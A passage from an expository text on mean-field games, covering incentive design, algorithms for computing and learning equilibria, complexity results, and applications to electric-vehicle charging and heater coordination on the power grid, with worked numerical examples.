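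A fixed toll of ½ has the same effect, but setting it requires knowing how long the first road takes. If that road took only 0.8 hours, the best share on the second road would be 40%. A toll equal to the current load would still produce that share, but the fixed toll would leave only 30% there. Setting either toll requires knowing how steeply delay rises with traffic and how drivers trade money against time.

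The same principle applies to dynamic games, where the correction can be a subsidy. In the moving-target game with s = ½, paying players 0.2 for each unit of their final position moves the equilibrium from 2/3 to the planner's solution of 0.8.

### Learning incentives for a large population

In real problems, designers can rarely write down the right toll. The general task is to choose rules θ, such as prices or auction rules, whose equilibrium gives the best outcome. Each candidate θ defines a new game, and solving these games is impractical with many players. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, solve the mean-field game instead. They prove that the designer's outcome then also has the usual error of order 1/√N, provided that rewards, transitions and the designer's objective change at most in proportion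 to changes in the mean field.

Auctions violate this assumption, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. Corecco and colleagues recover the same rate as long as the cutoff for winning does not fall exactly in a gap between the bids people make. A little randomness in everyone's bids is enough to prevent that.

The algorithm starts with a value of θ and runs several hundred steps of an iterative method that approaches the equilibrium. It then works back through those steps to calculate how a small change in θ would have changed the outcome, adjusts θ to improve the outcome, and repeats. Standard software for computing such derivatives stores every intermediate result. The new method stores far less, so an auction with 25 rounds needed 826 MiB of memory instead of 16,960 MiB. With 50 rounds, only the new method fitted on a single H100 graphics processor.

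In the first experiment, people on a beach want to be near a bar in the middle but away from crowds, and the designer sets a price for each spot to reduce congestion. The learned prices spread people out, more evenly with a maximum price of 0.8 than with 0.5. Exploitability stayed below 0.02 throughout, so the simulated crowd remained close to equilibrium.

The other experiments concern auctions held over several rounds. A neural network with about 200,000 parameters takes the bids as input and sets how many goods are sold in each round and what the winners pay. In most of the experiments, it was trained to maximize revenue. It earned more than a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, and more than networks trained by three methods that do not use derivatives. This held for risk-averse and risk-seeking bidders too. When the rules could not depend on the bids, the advantage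 over the first-price auction was much smaller. In the three main settings, which had four or five rounds, revenue in simulated auctions with about 100 bidders was already very close to the mean-field prediction. This is more reassuring than the theorem, whose worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

A payment from a bidder to the seller moves value without creating any, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean a better collective outcome. In another experiment, Corecco and colleagues maximised the sum of revenue and the bidders' gains, an objective closer to the planner's problem in this section.

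To use the algorithm, the designer needs a model of what players want, how their states change and how both depend on θ. The designer does not need the exact distribution of bidders' valuations. In one setting, the network trained on many random distributions and had to infer the current one from the bids. But all the bidders were simulated and played the equilibrium that the algorithm had computed. The method also does not account for the possibility of several equilibria, so a designer who relied on it could make the same mistake as an optimistic Stackelberg leader.

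## Computing and learning a mean-field equilibrium

The obvious way to compute a mean-field equilibrium is fixed-point iteration, which alternates between finding a best response and updating the mean field, as in the three-week epidemic. In some games the iteration never converges, even when the equilibrium is unique.

In the moving-target game with c = T = 1, m₀ = 1 and s = −3, players want to finish on the opposite side of zero from the crowd and three times as far out. If they expect an average of m, the actual average is (1 − 3m)/2. The two are equal at the equilibrium, m = 0.2. Each round multiplies the average's deviation from 0.2 by −1.5.

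| Round | Responding to the latest average | Responding to the running average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.203 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.202 |

The failure in the middle column occurs because players overreact to each forecast. Multiple equilibria are not the cause, since the game satisfies the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. The method in the right-hand column corrects the overreaction by averaging.

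### Damping and fictitious play

The simplest correction is damping, which moves the forecast only a fraction α of the way towards the new mean field. In this example, each round then multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5α, so the forecasts converge for any α below 0.8, and α = 0.4 reaches the equilibrium in one step. Guo and Laurière prove a general version. Let G(ν) be the forecast ν minus the mean field it produces. Suppose that when ν changes, G changes by at most M times as much, and the component of G's change in the direction of ν's change is at least μ times as large as ν's change. The damped method then converges whenever α is at most 1 and less than 2μ/M². Here μ = M = 2.5, which gives 0.8 again. In a realistic game, nobody knows μ and M in advance.

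Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for ordinary games, avoids the choice of α by letting the steps shrink. Round k has three steps:

1. Find a best response to the average of all mean fields so far.
2. Compute the mean field that this response would produce.
3. Include it in the average with weight 1/(k + 1).

The output is the average, because the individual best responses may never converge. In the two-channel game, each best response sends every device to a single channel, while the average approaches the equilibrium share of 2/3. To recover a policy from the average, one divides the share of players who are in a given state and take a given action by the total share in that state. If transitions depend on the mean field, this policy may not exactly reproduce that average.

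Under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, an idealised version of fictitious play with continuous updates provably converges. Yardim and colleagues list the time it takes for exploitability to fall below ε as order 1/ε. In potential games, fictitious play also works because it is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm applied to the potential. A player's costs are the derivatives of the potential, so the best response minimises a linear approximation of the potential, and the averaging takes a short step towards that minimiser.

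One can also average the players' controls instead of the mean fields. Suppose one best response is to move right at speed 2 and the next is to move left at speed 2. Averaging the mean fields gives a population in which half the players go each way, whereas averaging the controls gives one in which everyone stands still. Meynard (2026) proves in *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* that averaging the controls converges to the set of equilibria in a wide class of potential games without monotonicity. The proof also covers common noise, with a weaker notion of equilibrium, and costs that depend on what the other players are doing as well as where they are. It requires each player's cost to be convex in their own position and effort.

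Neither damping nor averaging helps when players overreact in the direction of the crowd. With s = 3, a forecast error grows by a factor of 1.5 and keeps its sign, so every mixture of the old forecast and the new average is farther from equilibrium than the old forecast. Guo and Laurière make the same point with a game in which players herd.

### Softer choices and mirror descent

Best responses are also unstable because they can jump. If channel A is even slightly faster, every device's best response is to use it. Entropy regularisation removes the jump by making players choose action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the action's value and τ is a "temperature". In a one-shot game, these probabilities are optimal for players who receive a bonus of τ times the entropy of their choice, a measure of its randomness.

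The bonus changes the equilibrium. In the two-channel game, the share on A is 2/3 without it, and the results with it are:

| Temperature τ | Share on A | Exploitability in the original game | Does undamped iteration converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.7% | 0.02 | no |
| 1 | 57.1% | 0.12 | yes |

If the temperature is high enough to stabilise the plain method, a device could still cut its delay by 0.12, or about a tenth. At τ = 0.1 the bias is small, but the devices jump between channels unless one also adds damping, for example with α = 0.2. Yardim and colleagues point out that the guarantees for learning stationary equilibria rely on heavy regularisation, so those algorithms converge to a biased answer however long they run.

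Online mirror descent uses the same formula without the bias. It starts from any policy that gives every action a positive probability and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean field that the current policy produces.
2. For each state, time and action, compute the value of taking that action and then continuing with the current policy.
3. Add this value, multiplied by a step size, to a running total for the action.
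4. Choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their totals.

This method requires computing only the value of the current policy, not a best response. In the two-channel game, the totals keep shifting in favour of A as long as A is faster, so the shares can stop changing only when the delays are equal. Starting from an even split with a step size of 1, the share on A rises to 62.2%, then 65.3%, then 66.2%. With a step size of 10, nearly all devices crowd onto one channel and then onto the other, and the shares never settle. As with fictitious play, the convergence proofs under monotonicity apply to continuous updates, and Guo and Laurière stress that the algorithm used in practice needs separate conditions on the step size.

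### Equilibrium as a minimisation problem

MF-OMO, short for mean-field occupation measure optimisation, gives up on imitating players who respond to one another. It writes down the conditions for equilibrium and searches for numbers that satisfy them. The unknowns are the mean field ν, a value Vₜ(s) for every state and time, and a slack zₜ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every action. Three conditions must hold:

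- The shares in ν follow from one period to the next according to the transition probabilities.
- Vₜ(s) = rₜ(s, a, νₜ) + E Vₜ₊₁(s′) + zₜ(s, a), so the slack is what a player loses by taking action a.
- The sum of νₜ(s, a)·zₜ(s, a) over all states, actions and times is zero, so nobody takes an action that loses anything.

The objective measures how badly a candidate violates these conditions, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria. If the first two conditions hold and V contains the optimal values, the sum in the third condition is the exploitability.

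In the messaging-service game, where joining costs 0.4, exploitability is x(0.4 − x) when the share x who join is below 0.4, and (1 − x)(x − 0.4) when it is above. It is zero at all three equilibria. Changing x in small steps that reduce exploitability leads from x = 0.1 to 0, from x = 0.9 to 1, and from x = 0.3 to 0.4. This last equilibrium is the tipping point, which a population of responding players would leave after the slightest disturbance. Minimising exploitability can therefore find equilibria that the other methods miss, including some that no real population would stay in.

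Guo and Laurière state a local guarantee for projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the objective and then returns to the nearest permitted point. Rewards and transitions must be smooth functions of the mean field, built from ordinary operations such as polynomials and exponentials. If the search starts close enough to an equilibrium, exploitability tends to zero, and if that equilibrium is isolated, the search converges to it. The guarantee does not require monotonicity. But the objective is generally not convex, so a search that starts farther away may get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

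They tested how close to an equilibrium a run must start to reach it, on a game with five states and at least three equilibria, in each of which the whole population gathers in one state. They started 20 runs from random points near each equilibrium, using NAdam, a faster variant of gradient descent that the theorem does not cover. Of the runs started in the smallest neighbourhood, 65 to 75% ended nearest the equilibrium they had started near, compared with 25 to 45% in the largest. Nearly all the others found a different equilibrium, and at most one run in 20 failed to cut exploitability to a thousandth of its initial value within 400 iterations. Repeated random starts are therefore a practical way to look for several equilibria, but they don't guarantee finding them all.

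### How the methods compare in experiments

Guo and Laurière compare seven kinds of algorithm on simulated crowds. In the first test, people start in 20 cells of a room on a 15-by-15 grid and have 20 moves to approach two attractions at the bottom while avoiding crowded cells. In the second, everyone starts in one corner of a 7-by-7 maze. When noise is added, each move has a 50% chance of an extra random displacement. Each algorithm was given the rules of the game and made 1,000 updates.

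| Game | Noise | Best result reported | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, weak congestion | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| Room, weak congestion | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| Room, congestion 10 times stronger | no | fictitious play with softmax | 0.53 |
| Room, congestion 10 times stronger | yes | fictitious play | 0.17 |
| Maze, weak congestion | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.045 |
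| Maze, weak congestion | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.000095 |

Spending one period a row farther from the bottom of the room lowers a player's payoff by about 2.7. An exploitability of 0.0077 is negligible by comparison, and even 0.53, which is a total over the whole game, is only a fifth of that one-period loss.

Congestion makes these games monotone, so each has only one equilibrium mean field. Plain fixed-point iteration still oscillated at high exploitability in the room and performed poorly in the maze. Replacing its best response with a softmax at τ = 0.1 did not stop the oscillation in the room. Mirror descent with a step of 0.1 was the best method under weak congestion but remained highly exploitable under strong congestion. Reducing the step to 0.01 lowered its exploitability there to 0.66 without noise and 0.48 with noise. Stronger congestion makes values more sensitive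 to the crowd, which has much the same effect as a larger step.

The ranking changed in an epidemic model with 50 or 100 periods, where the risk of infection depends on the mean field and the usual monotonicity theorems do not apply. Guo and Laurière gave each algorithm a similar amount of computing time. MF-OMO with the Adam optimiser reduced exploitability fastest, quickly bringing it below 1% of its initial value. In the 50-period game, no other method reached that level within the time allowed, and in the 100-period game only two other versions of MF-OMO did.

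*Bench-MFG* (2026), a test suite for stationary games, also found that mirror descent often reaches low exploitability but needs careful tuning. It recommends including plain fixed-point iteration in every comparison, since a more complex method that does not beat it has no advantage on that game. Algorithms with similar exploitability sometimes ended at visibly different mean fields, so it also recommends that researchers show the equilibrium they found along with its exploitability.

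### Why no method works for every game

Each guarantee so far relies on contraction, monotonicity, a potential or a good starting point. Yardim and colleagues show that without such structure, finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. This holds for stationary games whose rewards and transitions vary gradually with the population. It also holds for games with a fixed number of steps, even if the population doesn't affect transitions and affects rewards only linearly.

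The result is plausible because any two-player game can be turned into a mean-field game. A continuum of players is divided into two equal halves, one for each original player. Everyone chooses from the corresponding player's actions and earns their average payoff against the opposite half. This is a one-period mean-field game with linear rewards, and its equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the two-player game. A fast method for all mean-field games would therefore solve all two-player games quickly too. The construction also suggests why monotonicity helps. If the two-player game is zero-sum, the sum in the Lasry–Lions condition is always zero, which is the borderline case of monotonicity. Linear programming solves these zero-sum games quickly.

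For games with linear rewards and fixed transitions, Guo and Laurière describe a method that always succeeds in principle. In equilibrium, each action at each state and time either has no users or has zero slack. The method guesses which condition holds in each case, which leaves only a linear program to solve. But the battery problem, with ten charge levels, two actions and 24 hours, has 480 such cases and 2^480 possible guesses.

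Given the theorem, we should not expect a general-purpose solver that is guaranteed to work on every input. A particular model of traffic or charging may still be tractable, because crowding often makes such models monotone. The difficulty grows with the number of states, actions and time steps, so the theorem is no reason to return to the N-player game, which is even harder to describe. When the model is known, a failed computation is easy to detect, because one backward pass gives the best response and therefore the exploitability of any proposed policy, although this check cannot rule out other equilibria.

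### Learning when the model is unknown

The methods above need the transition probabilities and rewards. Reinforcement learning instead uses experience from a simulator or the real system. A common design keeps an outer loop such as fictitious play and approximates the best response inside it with a standard single-agent learning algorithm. *Bench-MFG* tested this design with two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, on a game in which people choose places on a beach. Final exploitability was similar to that with exact best responses, although it followed a different and more variable path during training.

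The number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy differs greatly between theoretical results. Among those that Yardim and colleagues compare for regularised, contractive stationary games, one bound grows like ε^(−4A), another like ε^(−4) and a third like ε^(−2), where A is the number of actions and ε is the distance from the regularised equilibrium. With two actions, halving ε multiplies these bounds by 256, 16 and 4 respectively. Because ε is measured from the regularised equilibrium, more data does not remove the bias that regularisation introduces.

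A simulator also differs from reality, and a population can amplify the difference, since each player's unexpected behaviour changes the conditions for the rest. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, has players optimise against the worst transition probabilities within a given range. An equilibrium of this game exists under fairly mild continuity conditions, and Wang gives an algorithm that converges to one under stronger assumptions. But using the equilibrium in a finite population requires a stability assumption that the ordinary theory does not need.

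### The "mean action" shortcut

Mean-field reinforcement learning also refers to a different idea, which Yaodong Yang and co-authors introduced in 2018. Each agent estimates the value of an action from the current state, its own action and the average action of its neighbours. If the actions are 0 and 1, the average is the share of neighbours who choose 1. Using the average keeps the number of inputs manageable however many neighbours there are.

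This is a modelling choice about a finite game. It does not take the number of players to infinity, and the policies it produces need not be close to a mean-field equilibrium. The average also omits which neighbour took which action. If five of an agent's ten neighbours attack, it may matter a great deal whether they are the five closest. With only four neighbours, the average stays random however large the population is, as it did for players on a ring.

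The average action is undefined when some agents have nothing to decide, such as drivers between junctions or jobs already in a queue. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Shan Yang, 2026) returns to the distribution of agents across states, which is always defined. At each step, some agents act and the others move according to a separate passive rule. The learning algorithm runs the current policy, records how the distribution changes, and improves the policy while treating that record as fixed. This is the alternating method again, and monotonicity alone would not make it converge, so the theorem requires the effect of crowding to outweigh the sensitivity of values and policies to the population.

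In the first experiment, 100 agents each choose one of five resources with values from 0.5 to 1.5. Each agent receives the value of its resource minus the square of the share of agents who choose it. The agents choose in batches, ranging from one agent at a time to all 100 at once. The learned policies earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent at every batch size. A greedy rule, which picks whatever looks best at the moment, earned 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they chose all at once, because they all picked the same resource.

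The equilibrium of this game can be worked out by hand. In a large population, 62.5% of the agents choose the best resource, 37.5% choose the second best, and all earn 1.109. A planner could raise the average to about 1.17 by sending some agents to the third-best resource. The learned policies earned 1.158, which is closer to the planner's average than to the equilibrium reward, so a high average reward is not evidence that agents have nothing to gain by switching.

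The mean-field prediction of the distribution was accurate, and its error fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000, which matches the 1/√N rate. In a second game, agents repeatedly joined queues at five servers that slowed sharply when overloaded. The learned policy earned 30% more than the greedy rule with 50 agents and 10% more with 150.

### Learning from recorded data

Sometimes agents cannot experiment and must learn from records of past behaviour. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) handles this case for 100 to 10,000 agents with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise. To generate plans for N agents, the model starts with about √N noisy trajectories, multiplies them until there is one for each agent, and steers them towards high rewards. Each agent carries out the first action of its plan, and the model then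 generates new plans.

The three test games were aligning spins with one's neighbours, a battle between two teams, and a task in which all agents share a reward that depends on the sum of their actions. For each game, Li and colleagues made four datasets of 1,000 episodes, ranging from expert play to a mixture of expert and random play. With 1,000 agents, their method had the highest return in 10 of the 12 cases, and with 10,000 agents, in 11. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 100, it scored 75.8 in the battle with medium-quality data, while an offline version of the mean-action method scored 62.1. Removing the interaction between trajectories lowered the score of Li and colleagues' method by 25 points on average across the three games.

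These are mainly results about cooperation, since the method maximises the average reward of the group. Li and colleagues prove separately that the policy is an approximate equilibrium, and report normalised exploitability below 0.02 in two of the games and below 0.05 in the battle with 10,000 agents. But they normalise by dividing by the maximum reward per step times H/(1 − γ), where H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor. A player's total discounted reward cannot exceed the maximum reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the divisor is H times too large to give a meaningful percentage. In the shared-reward game, which has 50 steps, a value of 0.02 would correspond to the most a player could earn. The estimates are also lower bounds, because they count only the deviations that three learning methods found.

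### One network for a family of games

All these methods start from scratch when a cost or the initial distribution changes. Hofgard, Cohen and Laurière (2026), in *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games*, train one network to solve a family of continuous-time games. They draw initial distributions and final costs at random, solve each game by alternating between the backward and forward equations, and train the network to reproduce the value functions. Given a new game from the family, the network returns the value function directly. The players' strategies follow from it, and the forward equation then gives the mean field.

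With 2,000 training samples, the network's predictions closely matched the numerical solutions for a four-state model in which each computer is either infected or not and either defended or not, for infection penalties from 0 to 10. The network also did well on a family of crowd-avoidance games with 3 to 10 states, each with its own adjustable final cost. Beyond 10 states, training became unstable and generating enough samples took too long, although a version with discrete time steps worked with 20 states.

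The theoretical error guarantee weakens as games gain states and parameters. For d states and k adjustable parameters, Hofgard and colleagues prove that the expected squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(d+k+4)) in the number of samples n, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving this bound takes about 500 times as many samples in the four-state, one-parameter model and about 17 million times as many in the ten-state, ten-parameter games. The method did far better in experiments than this worst-case bound. It also inherits the limits of the solver that produces its training data, and it assumes monotone costs because a network that returns one value function per game cannot represent a game with several equilibria.

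## Electric vehicles, heaters and the power grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. Operators have traditionally adjusted the output of power stations, but wind and solar output depends on the weather, so operators increasingly want demand to adjust as well. Some devices can easily shift when they use power. A car parked all night can charge at any hour, and a warm house can go without heating for a while.

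The number of devices makes central control difficult. *Decentralized Charging Control for Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2010) considers a scenario in which 30% of the 234 million vehicles in the United States are electric. Charging at 2 kW each, these 70 million cars would draw 140 GW, or 18% of the country's summer peak. A utility would have to schedule all of them, and many owners might not want it to control their charging.

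Mean-field methods suit this problem because each device is tiny compared with the grid and affects the others only through a shared quantity, such as the electricity price or the grid's frequency. The utility can broadcast a forecast of that quantity, and each device can use it to plan its own power use, so the utility doesn't need to know the owners' preferences.

### Filling the overnight dip in demand

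Later work on charging often builds on the model in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2013). Each car is a player that chooses how fast to charge in each hour of the night, and its battery must be full by morning. Let dₜ be all other demand in hour t and ūₜ the average charging rate, both in kW per car, and let c be the generating capacity per car. The price of electricity is an increasing function p of (dₜ + ūₜ)/c, the share of capacity in use. A car that charges at rates uₜ pays the sum of price times uₜ over the night. Each car takes the average schedule ū as given, and in equilibrium the cars' best schedules average to ū.

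If some hour were cheaper than one in which cars charge, their owners could save money by moving some charging to it. At equilibrium, all hours with charging therefore have the same price. Price depends on total demand in the same way in every hour, so total demand must also be equal across those hours. Charging thus fills the overnight dip in other demand, a pattern engineers call valley filling.

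Suppose the night has only two hours, with demand from other uses of 6 kW per car in the first and 7 kW in the second. Each car needs 3 kWh, and the price equals total demand per car. In equilibrium, cars take 2 kWh in the first hour and 1 kWh in the second, which brings total demand to 8 kW per car in both hours.

Valley filling is also what a planner would choose if the cost of supply is a convex function of demand. In the charging game, equal prices mean equal demand, and therefore equal marginal costs. Pigou's drivers waste time because the two roads have different delay functions, so a driver can face the same delay on either road but add more to total delay on one of them. If a drop in wind made electricity more expensive to produce in one hour, the charging equilibrium would still be efficient as long as the price equalled the marginal cost of production.

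### Why all the cars pick the same hours

Ma and colleagues propose that the cars find the equilibrium by negotiating before the night begins:

1. The utility broadcasts its forecast of other demand and of average charging.
2. Each car replies with its cheapest schedule.
3. The utility averages the replies and broadcasts the new average.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the schedules stop changing.

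The work for each car does not depend on how many others there are. But this method is plain fixed-point iteration, which does not converge in the two-hour example. If the first forecast contains no charging, every car picks the first hour because it is cheaper. Total demand would then be 9 kW in the first hour and 7 kW in the second, so every car switches to the second hour. That would make the totals 6 and 10 kW, so they all switch back.

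In their 2010 paper, Ma and colleagues simulated 10 million cars in the American Midwest, each with a 10 kWh battery and a maximum charging rate of 3 kW. In the first round, all the cars chose the hours when other demand was lowest, which created a sharp peak. In the second round, they avoided that peak and created two new ones. The forecasts then alternated between these two patterns forever. Ten million cars charging at 3 kW draw 30 GW, and the region's generating capacity was about 105 GW.

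To stop the oscillation, the researchers added a penalty of δ(uₜ − ūₜ)² for each hour in which a car departs from the average schedule. The best response is then

uₜ = max{0, ūₜ + (A − pₜ)/(2δ)},

where pₜ is the forecast price and A is whatever constant makes the car's total charge come out right. A car starts from the average schedule and moves some charging to hours with a price below A. The larger δ is, the less it moves. In the two-hour example, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 1/(2δ). With δ = 1, the amount that cars plan to charge in the first hour goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 kWh, approaching 2. If δ is below ¼, the forecasts overshoot by more each time.

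In general, if every car charges in all the hours concerned, the multiplier is about 1 − p′/(2δc), where p′ is the slope of the price function. This matches a second conference paper from 2010 with the same main title. In that paper, Ma and colleagues used the price function 0.15r², where r is the share of capacity in use, and a capacity of 10 kW per car. The slope is 0.2 when two thirds of capacity is in use, which is typical of the filled valley.

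| Penalty δ | Approximate error multiplier | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.33 | converges in a few rounds |
| 0.007 | −0.43 | converges |
| 0.003 | −2.3 | never converges |

The theorem guarantees convergence only for δ from 0.015 to just under 0.018, because it has to cover every price slope that could occur. It also requires the steepest slope to be less than twice the shallowest. Prices tend to rise very steeply near full capacity, so this condition is easier to meet on an ordinary night than during a shortage.

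### What the penalty costs

If all cars are identical, the penalty is zero in equilibrium because every car follows the average schedule. In a mixed fleet, cars with different needs cannot all follow it. Suppose half the cars need 10 kWh, half need 20 kWh, and all charge over the same ten hours. Each car then differs from the average by 0.5 kW in every hour. With δ = 0.015, each car's penalty adds up to 0.0375 over the night. If electricity costs 0.08 per kWh, that is about 5% of the bill for a car that needs 10 kWh and 2% for one that needs 20 kWh.

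The penalty also makes valley filling slightly imperfect, because some cars charge for fewer hours than others. In their 2013 paper, Ma and colleagues simulated a fleet in which 50% of cars needed 10 kWh, 30% needed 15 kWh and 20% needed 20 kWh. The charging period ran from 8 pm to 8 am, and total demand was flat from 10 pm, when all the cars were charging. A fleet in which every car had a 10 kWh battery filled the valley perfectly.

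The game has a valley-filling equilibrium even without the penalty, so the only difficulty is reaching it. Averaging the forecasts, as in fictitious play, also works. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) reduced the penalty to 0.0001 in the same charging problem. Plain iteration cycled, but averaging reached the valley-filling equilibrium. In *Optimal Decentralized Protocol for Electric Vehicle Charging* (2011), Gan, Topcu and Low have the utility steer the cars by adjusting the prices it broadcasts. Their method converges whatever the cars' maximum charging rates and deadlines.

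The penalty may still be useful after the negotiation ends. At the equilibrium the price is the same all night, so without a penalty an owner would pay no more for charging at full speed from 10 pm. If many owners did this, they would create a new peak. A fee for departing from the agreed schedule would discourage them, but only if the utility collected it.

### How many independent buyers are enough

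In a finite fleet, each car has a small effect on the price. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) compares the Nash equilibrium with the Wardrop equilibrium, in which cars ignore this effect. If N cars use the Wardrop schedules, a car that deviates can gain at most a constant divided by N. This bound is tighter than the usual 1/√N because the model has no randomness, so a car's own influence on the price is the only source of error.

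They also prove that average charging in the two equilibria differs by at most a constant divided by √N. In their simulations, the difference shrank at about this rate but was much smaller than the bound. In the two-hour example it shrinks even faster. With N identical buyers, charging per car in the first hour is 1/(2N + 2) kWh lower in the Nash equilibrium than in the Wardrop equilibrium. The difference is 0.25 kWh for a single buyer, 0.045 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred.

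N is the number of independent decision-makers, which may be far smaller than the number of cars. If one company controlled every car in the example, N would be 1, even with a million cars. The company would put 1.75 kWh into each car in the first hour instead of 2, to keep the price down in the hour when it buys the most.

The inefficiency from such behaviour tends to disappear as the number of buyers grows. *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games* (2016) simulated a 12-hour period in which the price coefficient rose from 0.1 in the first hour to 10 in the last. It averaged the excess cost of equilibrium over 100 random draws of the cars' charging needs for each fleet size. In these simulations, equilibrium charging approached the social optimum as the fleet grew.

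### Limits on local lines

The 2013 model has one price for the whole region and neglects congestion on power lines, assuming there is little at night. Many electric cars charging on one street may still overload its transformer. In *Efficient decentralized coordination of large-scale plug-in electric vehicle charging* (2016), Ma, Zou and colleagues warn that valley filling can require high charging power, which may overload local equipment and wear out batteries faster. They propose a different negotiation, which also converges to a unique, socially optimal schedule under mild conditions.

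Averaging is also much less reliable on a single street. Suppose each car is charging at 3 kW with probability one third, independently of the others. Ten million cars then draw 10 GW on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04% of that average. Twenty cars on one transformer draw 20 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3 kW, or almost a third.

Paccagnan and colleagues handle such limits by adding a surcharge to the price. A coordinator raises the surcharge in hours when planned charging exceeds the limit and lowers it in hours when planned charging is below the limit. If charging in the first hour of the two-hour example could not exceed 1.5 kWh per car, total demand would be 7.5 kW in the first hour and 8.5 kW in the second. A surcharge of 1 in the first hour would make both hours equally expensive, so moving more charging into the first hour would not save money.

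A test used 100 simulated cars with different energy needs, charging speeds and available hours. Average charging could not exceed 0.55 kW per car, and it reached this limit in the middle of the night. The algorithm found the equilibrium and the surcharges. The same method can limit charging by the cars connected to one substation, although neighbours on different substations might then pay different prices.

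### Heaters that share the effort

Heated homes can act as a large battery. Heating them a little more stores energy, and letting them cool a little frees electricity for other uses. An aggregator, a company that coordinates many customers' devices, can sell this flexibility on the energy market.

Suppose an aggregator wants to lower the average temperature of its customers' homes from 21 to 20 °C. Kizilkale, Salhab and Malhamé (2018), in *An integral control formulation of mean field game based large scale coordination*, point out that only the average needs to reach 20 °C. The simplest method, sending every heater a target of 20 °C, changes temperatures more than necessary. Homes that start at 19 °C even have to heat up, which offsets part of the cooling in the other homes.

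They instead program each heater to minimise the discounted total over time of

½qₜ(x − z)² + ½q₀(x − x₀)² + ½ru².

Here x is the home's temperature, x₀ is its temperature at the start, and u is the change in heating relative to what would hold it at x₀. The first term pulls the home towards z, the edge of a comfort range agreed with customers, which is 17 to 25 °C in the simulations. When the goal is to save energy, z is 17 °C. The other two terms resist the change. The weight qₜ is the same for every home. It grows while the average temperature is above the target and stays constant once the average reaches it. Other homes affect a heater's decision only through qₜ.

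Similar homes that start at different temperatures settle at the same fraction of the way from x₀ to z. If three homes start at 19, 21 and 23 °C, a pressure that moves each a quarter of the way to 17 °C takes them to 18.5, 20 and 21.5 °C, which gives the required average of 20 °C. The warmest home contributes most to the drop in the average, and none has to heat up.

In the mean-field equilibrium, the forecast path of the average temperature produces a path of qₜ that makes the heaters follow that forecast. Each heater can then use its own thermometer and the precomputed rule, so the aggregator does not have to monitor individual homes. The average never goes beyond the comfort limit, but individual homes might, because people open windows and cook. A local controller would have to override the rule if a home got too cold. The researchers leave limits on heating power to future work.

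The game can also have an undesirable equilibrium, in which the pressure grows without limit and drives homes to the edge of the comfort range instead of the target. Kizilkale and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm to search for a near-equilibrium that reaches the target.

They also simulated a forecasting error. The heaters were set for homes starting at an average of 21 °C and an outside temperature of −10 °C, but the true values were 21.5 and −11 °C. After 45 minutes, the average had settled at 20.5 °C instead of 20. The heaters then began to adjust the pressure using the measured average, and the average converged to 20 °C. So the rule can run without communication if the forecast is good, but correcting an error requires someone to measure the average and broadcast a signal based on it.

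### When devices act in step

Grid frequency is a shared signal that any device can measure from its own socket. In Europe it should be 50 Hz, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. If every refrigerator switched off when the frequency fell and on when it rose, they would all react at once and make the frequency swing back and forth.

Bauso (2014), in *A game-theoretic approach to dynamic demand response management*, designs a mean-field game in which cooling devices switch on and off at random, at rates they choose. Each device's cost depends on its temperature, its power use and how fast it switches. A device that is on incurs an extra cost when too many devices are on and earns a reward when too few are. Bauso gives conditions under which temperatures and switching stabilize despite disturbances.

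Random switching helps when only some appliances need to switch off. Suppose 500 refrigerators are running and the grid operator needs 50 of them to switch off. If all of them follow the same fixed rule, either none or all 500 switch off. If each switches off independently with probability 10%, about 50 do, with a standard deviation of about 7.

Refrigerators can also synchronize after a power cut. If 10,000 refrigerators each run a third of the time at independent moments, about 3,333 are on at once, with a standard deviation of 47. After a long power cut they are all warm, so all 10,000 start when the power returns and draw three times the usual load. They then reach their target temperature and switch off at about the same time. A price signal can similarly synchronize heaters that wait for an expensive hour to end, and Kizilkale and colleagues mention that operators need to predict the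 resulting "load rebound".

This breaks the assumption that devices are at independent points in their cycles, so the long-run average is no longer a good forecast. A time-dependent mean-field model can still work if it starts from the actual distribution of temperatures just after the event. The devices gradually drift out of step again if their cycles have different lengths. With a typical difference of 5%, two devices take about ten cycles to get half a cycle apart. Identical refrigerators are easier to model, but they would stay in step for longer.

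### From simulated devices to real customers

These charging and heating results come from proofs and computer simulations. Ma and colleagues used actual electricity demand in the Midwest on summer days in 2007, but the cars were simulated and followed their instructions perfectly. The simulations are therefore evidence that the algorithms work under the model's assumptions, but they don't show that a utility could rely on real customers to behave this way.

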